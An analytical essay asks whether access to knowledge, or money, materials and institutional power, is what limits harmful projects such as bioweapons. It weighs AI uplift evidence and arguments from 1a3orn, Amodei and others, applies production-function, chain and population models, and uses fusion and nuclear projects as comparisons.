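# Knowledge, capital and power as limits on the misuse of AI expertise

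## The claim that information is not what limits harmful projects

AI companies try to stop their systems from helping people do serious harm. Chatbots refuse certain questions, filters block some of their answers, and for a few kinds of sensitive work, companies check who a customer is before giving them full access. These are forms of knowledge gating, which means limiting who can get certain information or expert help. The practice rests on the seldom-stated assumption that a would-be wrongdoer will get less far without the information than with it.

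Some people doubt that a lack of information is what limits harmful projects. An ordinary person given a complete and correct design for a fusion reactor, a machine that would produce power by joining light atomic nuclei, could not build it, because they would have no fortune to spend, no engineers, no supplier willing to build the magnets, no site and no licence. Someone with a detailed plan for a large fraud has the same problem on a smaller scale, since they still need people to do the work, accounts to receive the money, and enough standing that a bank will deal with them. If harmful projects are generally like this, a chatbot that withholds the plan does little to prevent them, because the main obstacle is a lack of other resources.

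Much of what these people lack is capital, meaning money and the equipment, materials, premises, computing and paid services it buys. Most of the rest is institutional power, the ability to act through organisations, which includes authority, legal standing, access to banks and suppliers, and people who follow orders. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related distinction between capability and power. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and argue that a society can intervene between the two. They are writing about AI systems, but the distinction also applies to the owner of the reactor design.

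Arguing about this with evidence requires a measure of how much the information helps. The usual one is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful or dual-use task (one with both good and bad applications) when they add AI help to what they already have. Uplift therefore depends on the person's existing knowledge and resources. Someone with a search engine, a library card and a chemistry degree may gain very little from a chatbot that would greatly help a person with none of them.

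### Three things that go by the name of knowledge

People on both sides of this argument use "knowledge" for quite different things, as baking bread illustrates. A recipe is a set of published facts that anyone can look up. If the loaf comes out flat, a friend who bakes might ask a couple of questions, learn that the kitchen was cold, and suggest giving the dough another hour. That is advice fitted to a particular problem. Every fact in it may be in print somewhere, but no one could have told from a cookbook alone which one applied. The friend also knows by touch when the dough is ready, but can't pass that on in words. Practical skill of this sort, which people normally learn by doing or by example and find hard to put into words, is called tacit knowledge.

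Researchers who study biological weapons have long relied on this distinction. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI makes biological information easier for non-experts to get, but that a lack of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill still limits them. It also mentions an analysis according to which researchers have overstated those barriers.

The boundaries between kinds of knowledge are less firm than the bread example suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that general-purpose systems let novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than internet searches do, and can also supply "some kinds" of tacit knowledge. It sounds contradictory that text could supply knowledge people cannot put into words.

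Part of the answer is that testers use the term "tacit knowledge" more loosely. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test that the company built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some questions are obscure to anyone outside the field, and answering them would mean tracking down whoever wrote a paper or knowing the right people. Others concern troubleshooting, and only somebody who had tried the procedure would know the answer. No model in the test beat the experts' consensus score of 80%, but all of them beat 63%, the 80th-percentile score among individual experts with doctorates. So by the summer of 2025, models had learned a good deal of the practical knowledge that laboratory workers share informally. But multiple-choice questions have written answers, so the test measures practical knowledge that can be put into words but that nobody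 had bothered to write down, and does not measure manual skill.

That unwritten part may also shrink. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a knowledge management study, starts from the observation that experts struggle to explain their judgement but reveal it in their decisions. Language models can learn from those decisions, put the underlying rule into words, and pass it to novices. It is unclear whether this works for manual skills such as pipetting, which are harder to capture than decisions.

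The effect of knowledge gating depends on the kind of knowledge being withheld. Hiding a published fact is close to pointless. Refusing to help someone work out why an attempt failed could matter a lot or not at all, depending on what else that person lacks.

### 1a3orn's two principles

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn makes the sceptical case most explicitly, in the November 2023 essay *Propaganda or Science*. The essay is about open models, which developers publish for anyone to download, run and alter. Developers cannot take such a model back, and users can remove its refusals, so knowledge gating for open models more or less means not releasing them. 1a3orn asked what evidence about bioterrorism would justify withholding them, and proposed two tests.

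The substitution principle requires evidence that the models give people information they could not easily get elsewhere. If people can use another source with only a little inconvenience, the model adds nothing to the danger. 1a3orn gives the example of gunpowder. Stopping a chatbot from explaining it achieves nothing, because people can learn the same thing from an encyclopedia, a textbook or the novel *Blood Meridian*.

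The blocker principle requires evidence that lack of such information is a significant obstacle to the harm. 1a3orn gives the example of atomic bombs, where the chief obstacle is probably access to refined uranium rather than knowledge of the physics, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. 1a3orn suggests that biological weapons may be similar, with the main obstacle somewhere in production or testing. If, for example, that obstacle makes up 99.9% of the difficulty and lack of knowledge 0.1%, a model can remove only the 0.1%, and open models add only marginally to the danger.

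The figures are invented for a hypothetical. They also assume that difficulties add up, so removing a small one, such as a lack of knowledge, barely reduces the total. Some projects work this way. Others have several requirements that must all be met, and a person who lacks only the knowledge needs nothing else to succeed. Knowledge's share of the total difficulty is a poor measure of how much that person would gain from it, which is one reason the question needs a proper model.

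1a3orn's firmer support, beyond a hypothetical, was a paper by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, arguing that developing a bioweapon is a far bigger obstacle than the basic knowledge of how to make one. The description fits Montague (2023), *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*. Montague reasons that a biological agent capable of very large harm would have to spread geographically, be new to the defenders, and come out of a development process with all the ordinary constraints of technology projects. Montague concludes that only a deliberate and highly resourced actor could produce one, which rules out accidents and malevolent people without resources. The argument is theoretical because the empirical data do not exist, and it covers only the most consequential attacks. For those attacks, it is about as strong a capital-based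 argument as the literature contains.

In most of the essay, 1a3orn checks the citations in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a policy paper that gave biological weapons as one reason some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn found that a surprising number of its references on biological risk led back to a single experiment, in which groups of students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemics. The experiment had no comparison group using a search engine. The best remaining evidence was two statements from the AI company Anthropic, which judged that its models could speed up a bad actor compared with the internet alone, and that the effect was small but growing. Anthropic had not published the data behind that judgement.

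This criticism of the literature was fair at the time. An experiment without a search-engine group cannot show whether chatbots add anything to search engines, so the essay is better read as a complaint about missing evidence than as a finding that the risk was small. Readers who replied beneath it made two other valid points. First, Seger and colleagues had stated in a footnote that they did not claim existing models were already too risky, only that developers should assess the risk and be willing to withhold a model. Second, 1a3orn had weighed the benefits of open models against attacks like the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, whereas biosecurity researchers worry mainly about pandemics that could kill vastly more.

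1a3orn was writing about evidence from GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of that time, and one of the two principles has since held up better than the other.

Whether a model gives people more help than they could get from other sources depends on the model, and models have changed. The early evidence seemed to favour the sceptics. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) built a similar test into a general framework based on the "marginal risk" of open models, the additional risk compared with closed models or existing technology such as web search. It found that most studies of misuse had not properly assessed this risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes planning exercises by the RAND Corporation and OpenAI that did include such a comparison and found no statistically significant uplift. By February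 2026 the evidence had changed, at least for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised beginners' scores on such tasks, often to expert level.

The blocker principle concerns laboratories, suppliers and money, which a better chatbot does not by itself provide. Kapoor and colleagues had already suggested in a footnote that access to information might not be a major barrier and that stronger interventions might lie further downstream. Peppin and colleagues made this their central complaint. They argued that getting information is typically an early stage in a long chain, and said they knew of no empirical study that connected information from a language model to success in the later stages. Their argument is probably the best starting point for defending the sceptical case today.

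### Replies to the blocker principle

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) present 4,157 multiple-choice questions that measure how much hazardous knowledge a model holds, and a method for making models forget it. This work would be wasted if knowledge were not a real limit, so they had a practical reason to answer the "common objection" that equipment or supplies are the true bottleneck. They give three answers in an appendix.

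The first reply to this claim is that the other barriers may not last. Laboratory automation, outsourcing and community laboratories are making equipment and services easier to reach, so restrictions on knowledge that look redundant now could later become the main barrier. This is a forecast, so it gives a reason to prepare but doesn't show that the sceptic is wrong about the present.

The second answer challenges the uranium comparison itself. 1a3orn treats knowledge and materials as separate obstacles, so removing one does not lower the other. Li and colleagues reply that certain knowledge helps a person get past the barriers around equipment and supplies. The same thing happens in legal business, where someone who knows the trade knows which supplier to call, what a cheaper machine can do and which steps to contract out. Where this holds, the 0.1% and the 99.9% are not independent, and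 supplying the knowledge lowers both. How far it holds will vary, and enriched uranium has remained hard to get even for people who know more.

Finally, Li and colleagues argue that knowledge of more dangerous threats raises the expected harm even if every other bottleneck stays the same. Expected harm is the chance of success multiplied by the damage if the project succeeds. If the chance stays at one in ten thousand and the damage is ten times greater, the expected harm is also ten times greater. The calculation is correct if the chance stays the same, but a more ambitious project is usually harder. Montague's model implies that only rich, deliberate programmes could produce the worst agents. Li and colleagues call their point a "first approximation", which seems about right. They also caution that a model with a high score on their test may still be unable to combine its knowledge into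 the sequence of steps a weapon would require.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that he is worried about more than "fixed or static knowledge". A capable model could guide a person of average ability through a long process that would otherwise go wrong, helping to find and fix problems over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer with a computer they do not understand. In the bread example, the danger comes from the friend's help rather than the recipe, so an encyclopedia is not the substitute for the model that it is in the case of gunpowder. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports a milder version of this concern. Analysts see chatbots helping users to piece together scattered open information and feel surer of the procedure, while experts stress that viable biological weapons still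 require specialised knowledge, controlled materials and repeated hands-on work.

Amodei also argues that large-scale destruction has so far required both motive and ability, which the same person rarely has. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a great deal to lose. Someone who wants to kill large numbers of strangers usually has neither the training nor the patience. Amodei names some exceptions, including the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs through the post for years. But ability and motive may well be negatively correlated, and that correlation has protected society without people noticing. A model that gives anyone doctorate-level skill would break the correlation.

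This argument differs in kind from 1a3orn's, whose percentages describe how difficult one project is, not how many people might start one. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and the access to materials for work of this kind. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a million would want to use them for mass murder. A group of 30,000 would then contain 0.03 such people on average, and fewer if the correlation is negative. A group of 30 million would contain 30 on average. That increase matters even if each project remains difficult.

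The blocker principle applies here too. The estimate of 30,000 covers both skills and materials, but a chatbot can add only skills. If the newcomers have no laboratory or supplier, the number of people who could succeed grows by far less. Amodei answers that advances in molecular biology have already lowered the barrier, especially for materials, and that expertise is now the large obstacle that remains. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published the same year by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that AI may lower some information barriers, but hold that an attacker must still procure materials, get access to specialised equipment and apply tacit know-how. This is probably the main disagreement between the two camps. It concerns laboratory work, so testing chatbots alone will not settle it.

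Amodei also reports measurements from mid-2025 suggesting that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge adds nothing, but other things could still matter more, since a very small chance remains very small when tripled.

The objection that Amodei rates most highly concerns motive rather than capital: people who are able to cause harm may not choose to. Disturbed people may lack the patience for a project lasting months, even with an AI guiding them throughout, and they may not want a weapon that could infect them and whose victims they cannot choose. Amodei calls this flimsy protection because motives change, organised terrorists have shown plenty of patience, and one exception would be enough.

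### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that information is not what limits harmful projects has been used to mean two different things. The strong version is that knowledge adds nothing, so restricting access to it does not change the number of harmful projects that succeed. The weak version is that knowledge adds something, but less than money, materials, staff or standing.

1a3orn's principles offer two arguments for the strong claim. Either people can get the information elsewhere, or something else is stopping them and would still stop them if they had it. The first argument works well for published facts but poorly for tailored advice. The second applies to the owner of the reactor design and, on Montague's account, to every poorly resourced person who dreams of causing a catastrophic pandemic. It does not apply to a group with plenty of money but unskilled technicians, and one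 such group is enough to refute the strong claim as a general rule.

The weak claim is much easier to defend, and it is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's position. It is also compatible with nearly everything Li et al. and Amodei maintain. Amodei, for example, wants companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, to complement safeguards on models.

The two claims support different policies. If the strong claim were true, knowledge gating would turn away students, doctors and security researchers without making anyone safer, so developers ought to drop it. Governments could then follow Montague's advice and use their intelligence services to look for the large footprint of a serious weapons programme, instead of trying to control access for the many people who work with biotechnology.

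The weak claim supports a different conclusion, that money and attention should go first to whatever limits harmful projects most. For biology, that might mean screening orders and tracking dangerous materials. Whether to restrict knowledge as well then depends on how much inconvenience the restriction causes and how serious the potential harm is. Reducing an enormous expected loss by even a small share can justify a lot of inconvenience, but reducing petty fraud by the same share justifies hardly any.

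The hypothetical in 1a3orn's essay is a version of the weak claim. If knowledge were only 0.1% of the difficulty, open models would add only marginally to the danger, and bioweapons would be a poor reason to outlaw them. 1a3orn does not claim to have shown that this condition holds, but concludes that Seger and colleagues misrepresented the state of the evidence and insists that a serious policy paper must also weigh the benefits of open models against any added risk. Someone could accept all of this and still want a filter on a commercial chatbot, because a filter is a much smaller burden than a ban. Amodei says that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models.

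## How to tell which resource limits a project

The weak claim does not specify how much less knowledge contributes to a project than the other requirements do. Two people can agree on every fact about a project and still disagree about this, because they have different ideas of how its requirements combine. A small requirement hardly matters if the contributions simply add up, but it can matter a great deal if the project fails when any one requirement is missing.

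Four models cover most of the argument. The main question for each is what happens when knowledge improves and everything else stays the same. The examples use a bakery, which needs knowledge (how to bake and run a shop), capital (premises and ovens) and a little institutional power (a licence, a bank account and reliable staff).

### Added costs

In the simplest model, every requirement takes money or time, and a person goes ahead if they have enough of both. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, and learning how to do it takes one of them, matching the 0.1% in 1a3orn's example. A chatbot that taught everything instantly would cut the total to 999 hours. It would help only people who could spare 999 hours but not 1,000, and there are probably few of them.

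That one hour of learning depends on the person as well as the project. A trained baker who opens a shop spends almost no time learning to bake, while someone who has never made a loaf might need a year. If learning took 400 of the 1,000 hours, free expertise would cut the total to 600, and many more people would have time for the project. So any estimate of knowledge's share of the difficulty has to include a description of the person attempting the project.

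In the model, people can also trade one requirement for another. They can hire a baker or learn the trade themselves, depending on whether they have more money or time to spare. Their overall budget limits them, rather than any single input, and an hour saved on learning helps exactly as much as an hour saved on fitting the oven. This is a fair description of projects where everything is for sale, but a poor one of projects with a requirement that the person can't buy at all, such as the licence for a fusion reactor.

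### The weakest link

The opposite assumption is that inputs can't replace each other at all:

output = min(knowledge, capital, power)

Here "min" means the smallest of the three. Suppose a baker knows enough to run five shops, has the money for two, and has the standing with landlords and licensing officers to open three. The baker will run two shops. A management course that raised the baker's knowledge from five shops' worth to fifty would still leave two shops. Money for four shops would raise the number to three, because standing would then be the limit.

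This is the model behind the term "binding constraint" and the blocker principle. Development economists use the same idea to advise governments. In *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, Rodrik describes a method called growth diagnostics. It starts from the observation that some of a poor country's constraints limit growth more than others, so a sensible government looks for the most serious ones before it reforms anything. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* gives the method's definition of the most binding constraint, which is the distortion whose removal economists estimate would add the most growth. The definition is useful outside economics because it ranks obstacles by the effect of removing them, not by how large or expensive they look.

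The weakest-link model is usually a sceptic's model, but sceptics seldom mention that the binding constraint changes as a person's circumstances change. If the baker had enough money and standing for ten shops but enough knowledge for only five, knowledge would become the limit. Cutting the original baker's knowledge from five to three changes nothing, while cutting it to one closes a shop. Knowledge gating can therefore work on someone whose money is the scarcer input today, but only if it keeps their knowledge below what their money would support.

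### Partial substitution

Most projects fall somewhere between a bill and a weakest link. A skilled baker can get decent bread out of a bad oven, but not out of no oven. Economists describe this sort of partial substitution with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)C^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, K is knowledge, and C is capital, which can stand here for everything other than knowledge. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on knowledge. The number r, which can't be above 1, sets how easily one input replaces the other. With r at 1 the formula is just a weighted sum, as in the model of added costs. As r falls towards minus infinity, the formula turns into the weakest link. (The "elasticity" in the name is 1/(1 − r), which measures how readily producers switch between inputs when relative prices change. It is "constant" because it is the same for every mix of the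 two.)

The sign of r matters most. When r is negative, the knowledge term shrinks towards zero as K grows, because a negative power means division (K^−1 is 1/K). Output therefore approaches a ceiling that depends only on capital, C. With r = −1 and a = 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1/K + 1/C). If K and C both start at 1, output starts at 1, and raising K alone can never take it past 2.

| Knowledge (capital fixed at 1) | Output, weighted sum (r = 1) | Output, r = −1 | Output, weakest link |
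|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.82 | 1 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 1.98 | 1 |
| Growing without end | No ceiling | Approaches 2 | 1 |

Knowledge can more than double a person's output if they start with little of it. A beginner with a well-equipped kitchen might have capital of 1 and knowledge of 0.01. Their output starts at about 0.02, and unlimited knowledge would raise it to nearly 2, a gain of about a hundredfold. Under the same formula, extra knowledge helps someone who has the equipment but lacks the skill far more than it helps an expert, whose output would barely change.

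*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), a Brookings working paper by an AI researcher and an economist, applies this function to the whole economy. It separates a physical sector, which acts on the world, from an intelligence sector, which makes those actions less wasteful. Its baseline value of r is −0.67, taken from estimates of how capital and labour replace each other in US manufacturing because nobody has measured r directly for these two sectors. Because r is below zero, output levels off however fast AI improves, as long as the physical sector stays the same size. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. It disappears when they change r to 0.25.

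The ceiling may still be high. Kording and Marinescu give the physical sector a weight of 0.2, and if both sectors start at 1, their formula puts the ceiling at about eleven times the starting output. They chose that weight for illustration, so this figure is not a forecast. A sceptic who has shown that knowledge and capital are complements has established that a ceiling exists, but still has to show that it is low.

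*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) uses a similar function for research projects, which are closer in scale to the projects at issue here. A research team has a fixed budget and many tasks, some for people and some for machines. Suppose r is −1, a third of the budget goes to machines, and the machines become infinitely good at their tasks. Research then speeds up by a factor of only 2.25, and part of that gain comes from the team moving the money it saves to its slower tasks. If the team couldn't move the money, research would speed up by a factor of only 1.5.

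The limit is much higher when AI takes over more of the tasks. If infinitely capable machines also did a quarter of the work people now do, research could go up to four times as fast, and if they did 90% of it, up to 225 times. In Jones's model, the range of tasks AI can do matters far more than how well it does them. The same reasoning suggests that a system that can also order supplies, manage contractors and run equipment would leave less work to hold a project back than a chatbot that only answers questions.

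How much this applies to a given field depends on its value of r. Jones cites earlier estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which r is below zero in every field and around −1 in the median field. Those estimates came from differences between the people on research teams, so they are indirect evidence about machines, though still better than a guess.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

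Jones took the question from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mainly about the good that AI could do. Amodei suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more gets done when intelligence increases and the other inputs do not. In the essay's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei expects several things to limit even a very intelligent system, including the speed of the physical world, missing data, the unpredictability of some systems, physical laws, and human constraints such as legal requirements and habits.

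This list is for honest work, and a wrongdoer's list would differ. The rules on clinical trials slow down a drug company because it obeys them. Someone who ignores the rules saves that time but has to get past suppliers, banks and police, who have more reason to stop them than to stop a drug company.

Amodei also thinks the constraints change with time. At first the other factors limit intelligence heavily, but later it "increasingly routes around" them, though it can never get around some, such as physical laws. Researchers who lack data may design the instrument that collects it, and researchers who need slow animal experiments may find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. In the production function, knowledge either increases the amount of capital or raises r by making capital easier to replace. Li and colleagues similarly argued that knowledge helps people overcome the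 barriers around equipment and supplies.

If this is right, the ceiling matters less in the long run than in the short run, and the dispute is partly about how long the short run lasts. Amodei calls the speed and order of these changes "the key question" and doesn't claim to have a general answer. For misuse, the answer probably varies a lot. A person may be able to find within days a cheaper way to do a computation, while finding another way to get a controlled material could take years, if it is possible at all.

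### A chain of steps

The production function measures how much a project yields. Many projects either succeed or fail, and these are more naturally treated as a series of steps, each with its own chance of success. Suppose the chance is 0.4 for getting the knowledge right, 0.05 for getting the materials and 0.1 for organising the work. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one in 500.

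If AI help doubles the first figure, from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of overall success also doubles, to 0.004. In the weakest-link model, by contrast, better knowledge would have done nothing while materials were so much scarcer. In a chain, any step that can still fail is worth improving, but the knowledge step has less room for improvement than the others. Perfect knowledge would raise the overall chance to 0.005, which is 2.5 times its original value. Perfect organisation would raise it tenfold, and a guaranteed supply of materials would raise it twentyfold.

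These figures support the sceptics only from the point of view of someone trying to complete the project. For someone trying to prevent it, halving the chance of success at the knowledge step, from 0.4 to 0.2, halves the overall chance to 0.001, and so does halving the chance at the materials step. The 2.5 and the 20 measure how much each step could still improve, not how much protection comes from making it harder. In this model a defender should make whichever cut costs least for the same proportional effect, and that could well be a cut to the knowledge step, even though that step is the easiest of the three.

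The effect of added knowledge also depends on what the person already has. Doubling the chance of success at the knowledge step adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall chance for the person above, but raises it from 40% to 80% for someone who already has the materials and the organisation. The second case is more worrying, even though the overall chance doubles in both.

The multiplication depends on the steps being independent and on the person following a fixed route through them. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, because knowledge may improve later steps as well as its own, and a person who finds one route blocked can look for another. A US National Academies review of the government's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment concluded that probabilistic event trees, which break an attack into branches in much the same way, are insufficient on their own for modelling terrorism. A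 chain is useful for finding out which assumptions matter, provided the result isn't treated as a measurement.

### A population

Each model so far describes a single project. A government or an AI company has to consider everyone who might start one, and the result can then be quite different.

Suppose that of 10,000 ill-intentioned people, 1% have the necessary skill and 10% have the money, and that the two are independent. Then 100 people have the skill, 1,000 have the money, and 10 have both. Because skill is scarcer than money here, giving everyone the skill would raise the number able to act from 10 to 1,000, while giving everyone the money would raise it only to 100.

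Each person in this example is limited by their scarcest resource, so the sceptics are right that knowledge alone would not make most of them dangerous. Of the 10,000, 8,910 have neither skill nor money and would remain unable to act even with a perfect tutor. Another 100 already have the skill. The remaining 990, just under a tenth, have money but no skill, and would become dangerous if someone taught them. Teaching them would raise the number of dangerous people from 10 to 1,000. A study of typical members of the 10,000 would correctly find that knowledge alone does not help them, but it would miss nearly all of the danger.

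The result depends on the assumption that skill and money are unrelated. If all 100 skilled people also had money, 100 people could act at the start. Removing the skill barrier would then multiply that number by ten instead of a hundred, and removing the money barrier would change nothing. If none of the skilled people had money, nobody could act until one of the barriers was removed. Amodei's argument about motive also depends on a correlation, in this case between the ability to do harm and the wish to do it.

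*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* argues that the same information can be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state and harmless in the hands of a would-be terrorist who can't use it. It concludes that sharing easily discovered information does little harm when the likely wrongdoers are few and highly sophisticated, since they probably have it already, but can be risky when they are many and unsophisticated. This is a problem for the substitution principle, because in a large group many people could get the information elsewhere but never do.

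### Published models of biological risk

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, combine the chain and the population to study biological risk. They assume that an actor must pass a number of independent steps, that more powerful actors are more likely to pass each one, and that powerful actors are far rarer than weak ones. In their model, if a harmful event occurs, a powerful actor probably caused it, but weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

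Suppose a project requires every step to succeed, and there are 100 weak actors for every strong one. A strong actor has a 0.9 chance of passing each step, and a weak actor has a 0.3 chance. With six steps, the strong actor succeeds about 53% of the time, while a weak actor succeeds fewer than once in a thousand attempts, so 100 of them can expect only 0.07 successes in total. With two steps, the strong actor can expect 0.81 successes and the 100 weak actors can expect nine. A long chain of steps therefore stops nearly all weak actors, but this protection falls quickly as the chain gets shorter. On this model, AI that lets a person skip a step or hand it over entirely is more worrying than AI that makes one step a little easier.

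Sandberg and Nelson's results concern the shape of the risk, while Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, tried to estimate its size. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models what it would mean for society if an AI system passed certain tests of biological skill and attack planning. The model covers only individuals or very small groups trying to cause an epidemic. Its six parameters are the number of people of each relevant type, the share with the technical ability, the share whom the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

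Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people have the ability now, and that a future AI system that passed both tests would raise this to about 981,000 without further precautions. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The risk would grow about sevenfold, less than the elevenfold growth in the number of capable people, because most of the newcomers belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely than trained biologists to attempt an attack.

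These are judgements, and the ranges around them are very wide. For the scenario with AI, Righetti's range for the yearly chance runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% without the AI system and 0.6% with it. These are reassuringly close to Righetti's estimates, but the reviewers had Righetti's report when they made them. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) put a similar question to 46 experts in a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports that these experts also expected a substantial rise in the risk of a large human-caused epidemic if language models reached certain levels of performance.

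Righetti's model treats an improvement in laboratory skill as an increase in the number of people who could do the work, from 89,000 to 981,000. A sceptic should dispute that increase. Someone who thinks few of the newcomers would have a laboratory and supplies can put in a lower number, and the estimated rise in risk shrinks accordingly. An explicit model is useful mostly because it turns a general disagreement about whether "information is the bottleneck" into a disagreement about one figure, which somebody can try to measure.

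### Two practical tests

The most direct way to find out whether an input limits a project is to supply it and see whether more people succeed. Testers can give AI help to one of two similar groups and set both the same task. They can't do this with a real weapon, so the task has to be a harmless one that requires similar skills.

If the group with AI does clearly better, lack of knowledge was holding people back under the conditions of the test. If both groups do well, AI made no difference, and Righetti concludes in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that safeguards on models are then probably not the way to reduce the risk. If both groups do badly, the AI's advice may have been poor, or the obstacle may have been something that no advice could fix. A third group working with a human expert would help to tell these apart, because if that group also failed, knowledge was probably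 not the obstacle.

The result of a test depends on what the testers provide. If they provide all the equipment and materials, they measure how much AI helps someone who already has them. That result applies to a well-funded group but overestimates the help to someone working alone in a garage. To find out how knowledge and materials combine, testers would have to vary both, giving one group extra knowledge, another extra materials, a third both and a fourth neither. In the chain model above, doubling the chance of success at either the knowledge step or the materials step raises the overall chance from 0.002 to 0.004, and doubling both raises it to 0.008. If the gains simply added up, doubling both would give 0.006. In a weakest-link project where the two inputs start out equally scarce, more of one would not help without more of the other.

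No one could measure such small differences directly. With 100 people in each group and chances of success of 0.002 and 0.004, it is more likely than not that nobody in either group would succeed. Testers therefore use easier tasks or single steps, where enough people succeed to measure a difference between the groups. This tells them how much AI helps with a step, but they still need to estimate its effect on the remaining steps to say how much it helps with the whole project.

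The other test is to look for past projects that had plenty of one input and failed anyway. In those cases that input was not enough, and something else must have stopped them. The best-known case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with a great deal of money and an interest in weapons. One such failure refutes the claim that money is all a project needs, but it is much weaker evidence about how important the missing input was. In the chain example, a group with guaranteed materials and organisation would still fail 60% of the time at the knowledge step, so a single failure or success might be luck.

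When people succeed despite being short of a resource, they also show that a project can do without it, or with less of it than experts had thought. People who had the knowledge but lacked the money are the hardest cases to find, because most of them would never have started, so they left no failed project for a historian to study.

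## Fusion reactors and nuclear weapons

Fusion reactors and atomic bombs are the two examples that best support the sceptics, because information alone is almost useless to someone trying to build either. No private person could build a fusion power station, because some of the necessary knowledge does not exist yet and finding it costs billions. By the 1960s, able physicists could work out much of an atomic bomb's design from published sources, but the main obstacle is obtaining a material that only large industrial plants can make.

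### What a fusion power station still lacks

ITER, an international fusion experiment under construction in the south of France, gives an idea of the money and staff a fusion project can require. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors warned that Europe's contribution alone had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, as Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*. The United States paid more than $2.9 billion between 2007 and 2023, about 9% of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*. The ITER Organization, which runs the project, had 1,066 staff in 2023, not counting the people who make the parts in member countries' factories.

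ITER also needs its member governments to keep agreeing. Its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi (2025), writes that the project's Council has signalled approval of a new schedule, and of the costs up to the end of 2028 if the member governments consent. Under the 2016 plan, the machine would have run briefly in 2025 and started using its full fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen), in 2035. The replacement plan (ITER, 2024) starts research in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039.

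Most of the delay came from building the reactor. In a presentation, ITER's Alain Becoulet blames late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. Assembly has gone better lately. ITER's reactor vessel consists of nine modules, and the sixth went in almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Even perfect drawings would not have been enough to install the seventh, which, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), engineers lowered into place in late November with less than five centimetres to spare on each side.

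Private companies are trying to develop fusion power sooner and for less money. The Fusion Industry Association, their trade body, surveyed 56 of them in 2026. They had raised $4.48 billion in the year to July, a record for any year, and $14.24 billion over six years, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). Weeks later one of them, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, announced another $1 billion, the industry's largest single round since 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). The technology is still unproven at commercial scale, as Marshall (2026) notes in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*, although 71% of the companies expect a plant to supply the grid by the 2030s.

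*Global Fusion Industry Raises Nearly $4.5 Billion in a Year* (2026, in Chinese), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports more of the survey's results. Together the companies employ over 16,000 people. Their estimates of what they each need to reach commercial power range from $100 million to $10.9 billion, with an average of about $2.7 billion. If all 56 needed the average, the total would be around $150 billion, roughly ten times what they have raised. Two-thirds of them named funding as their biggest near-term problem. Companies looking for investors can be expected to say that, but the sums are plausible compared with ITER's.

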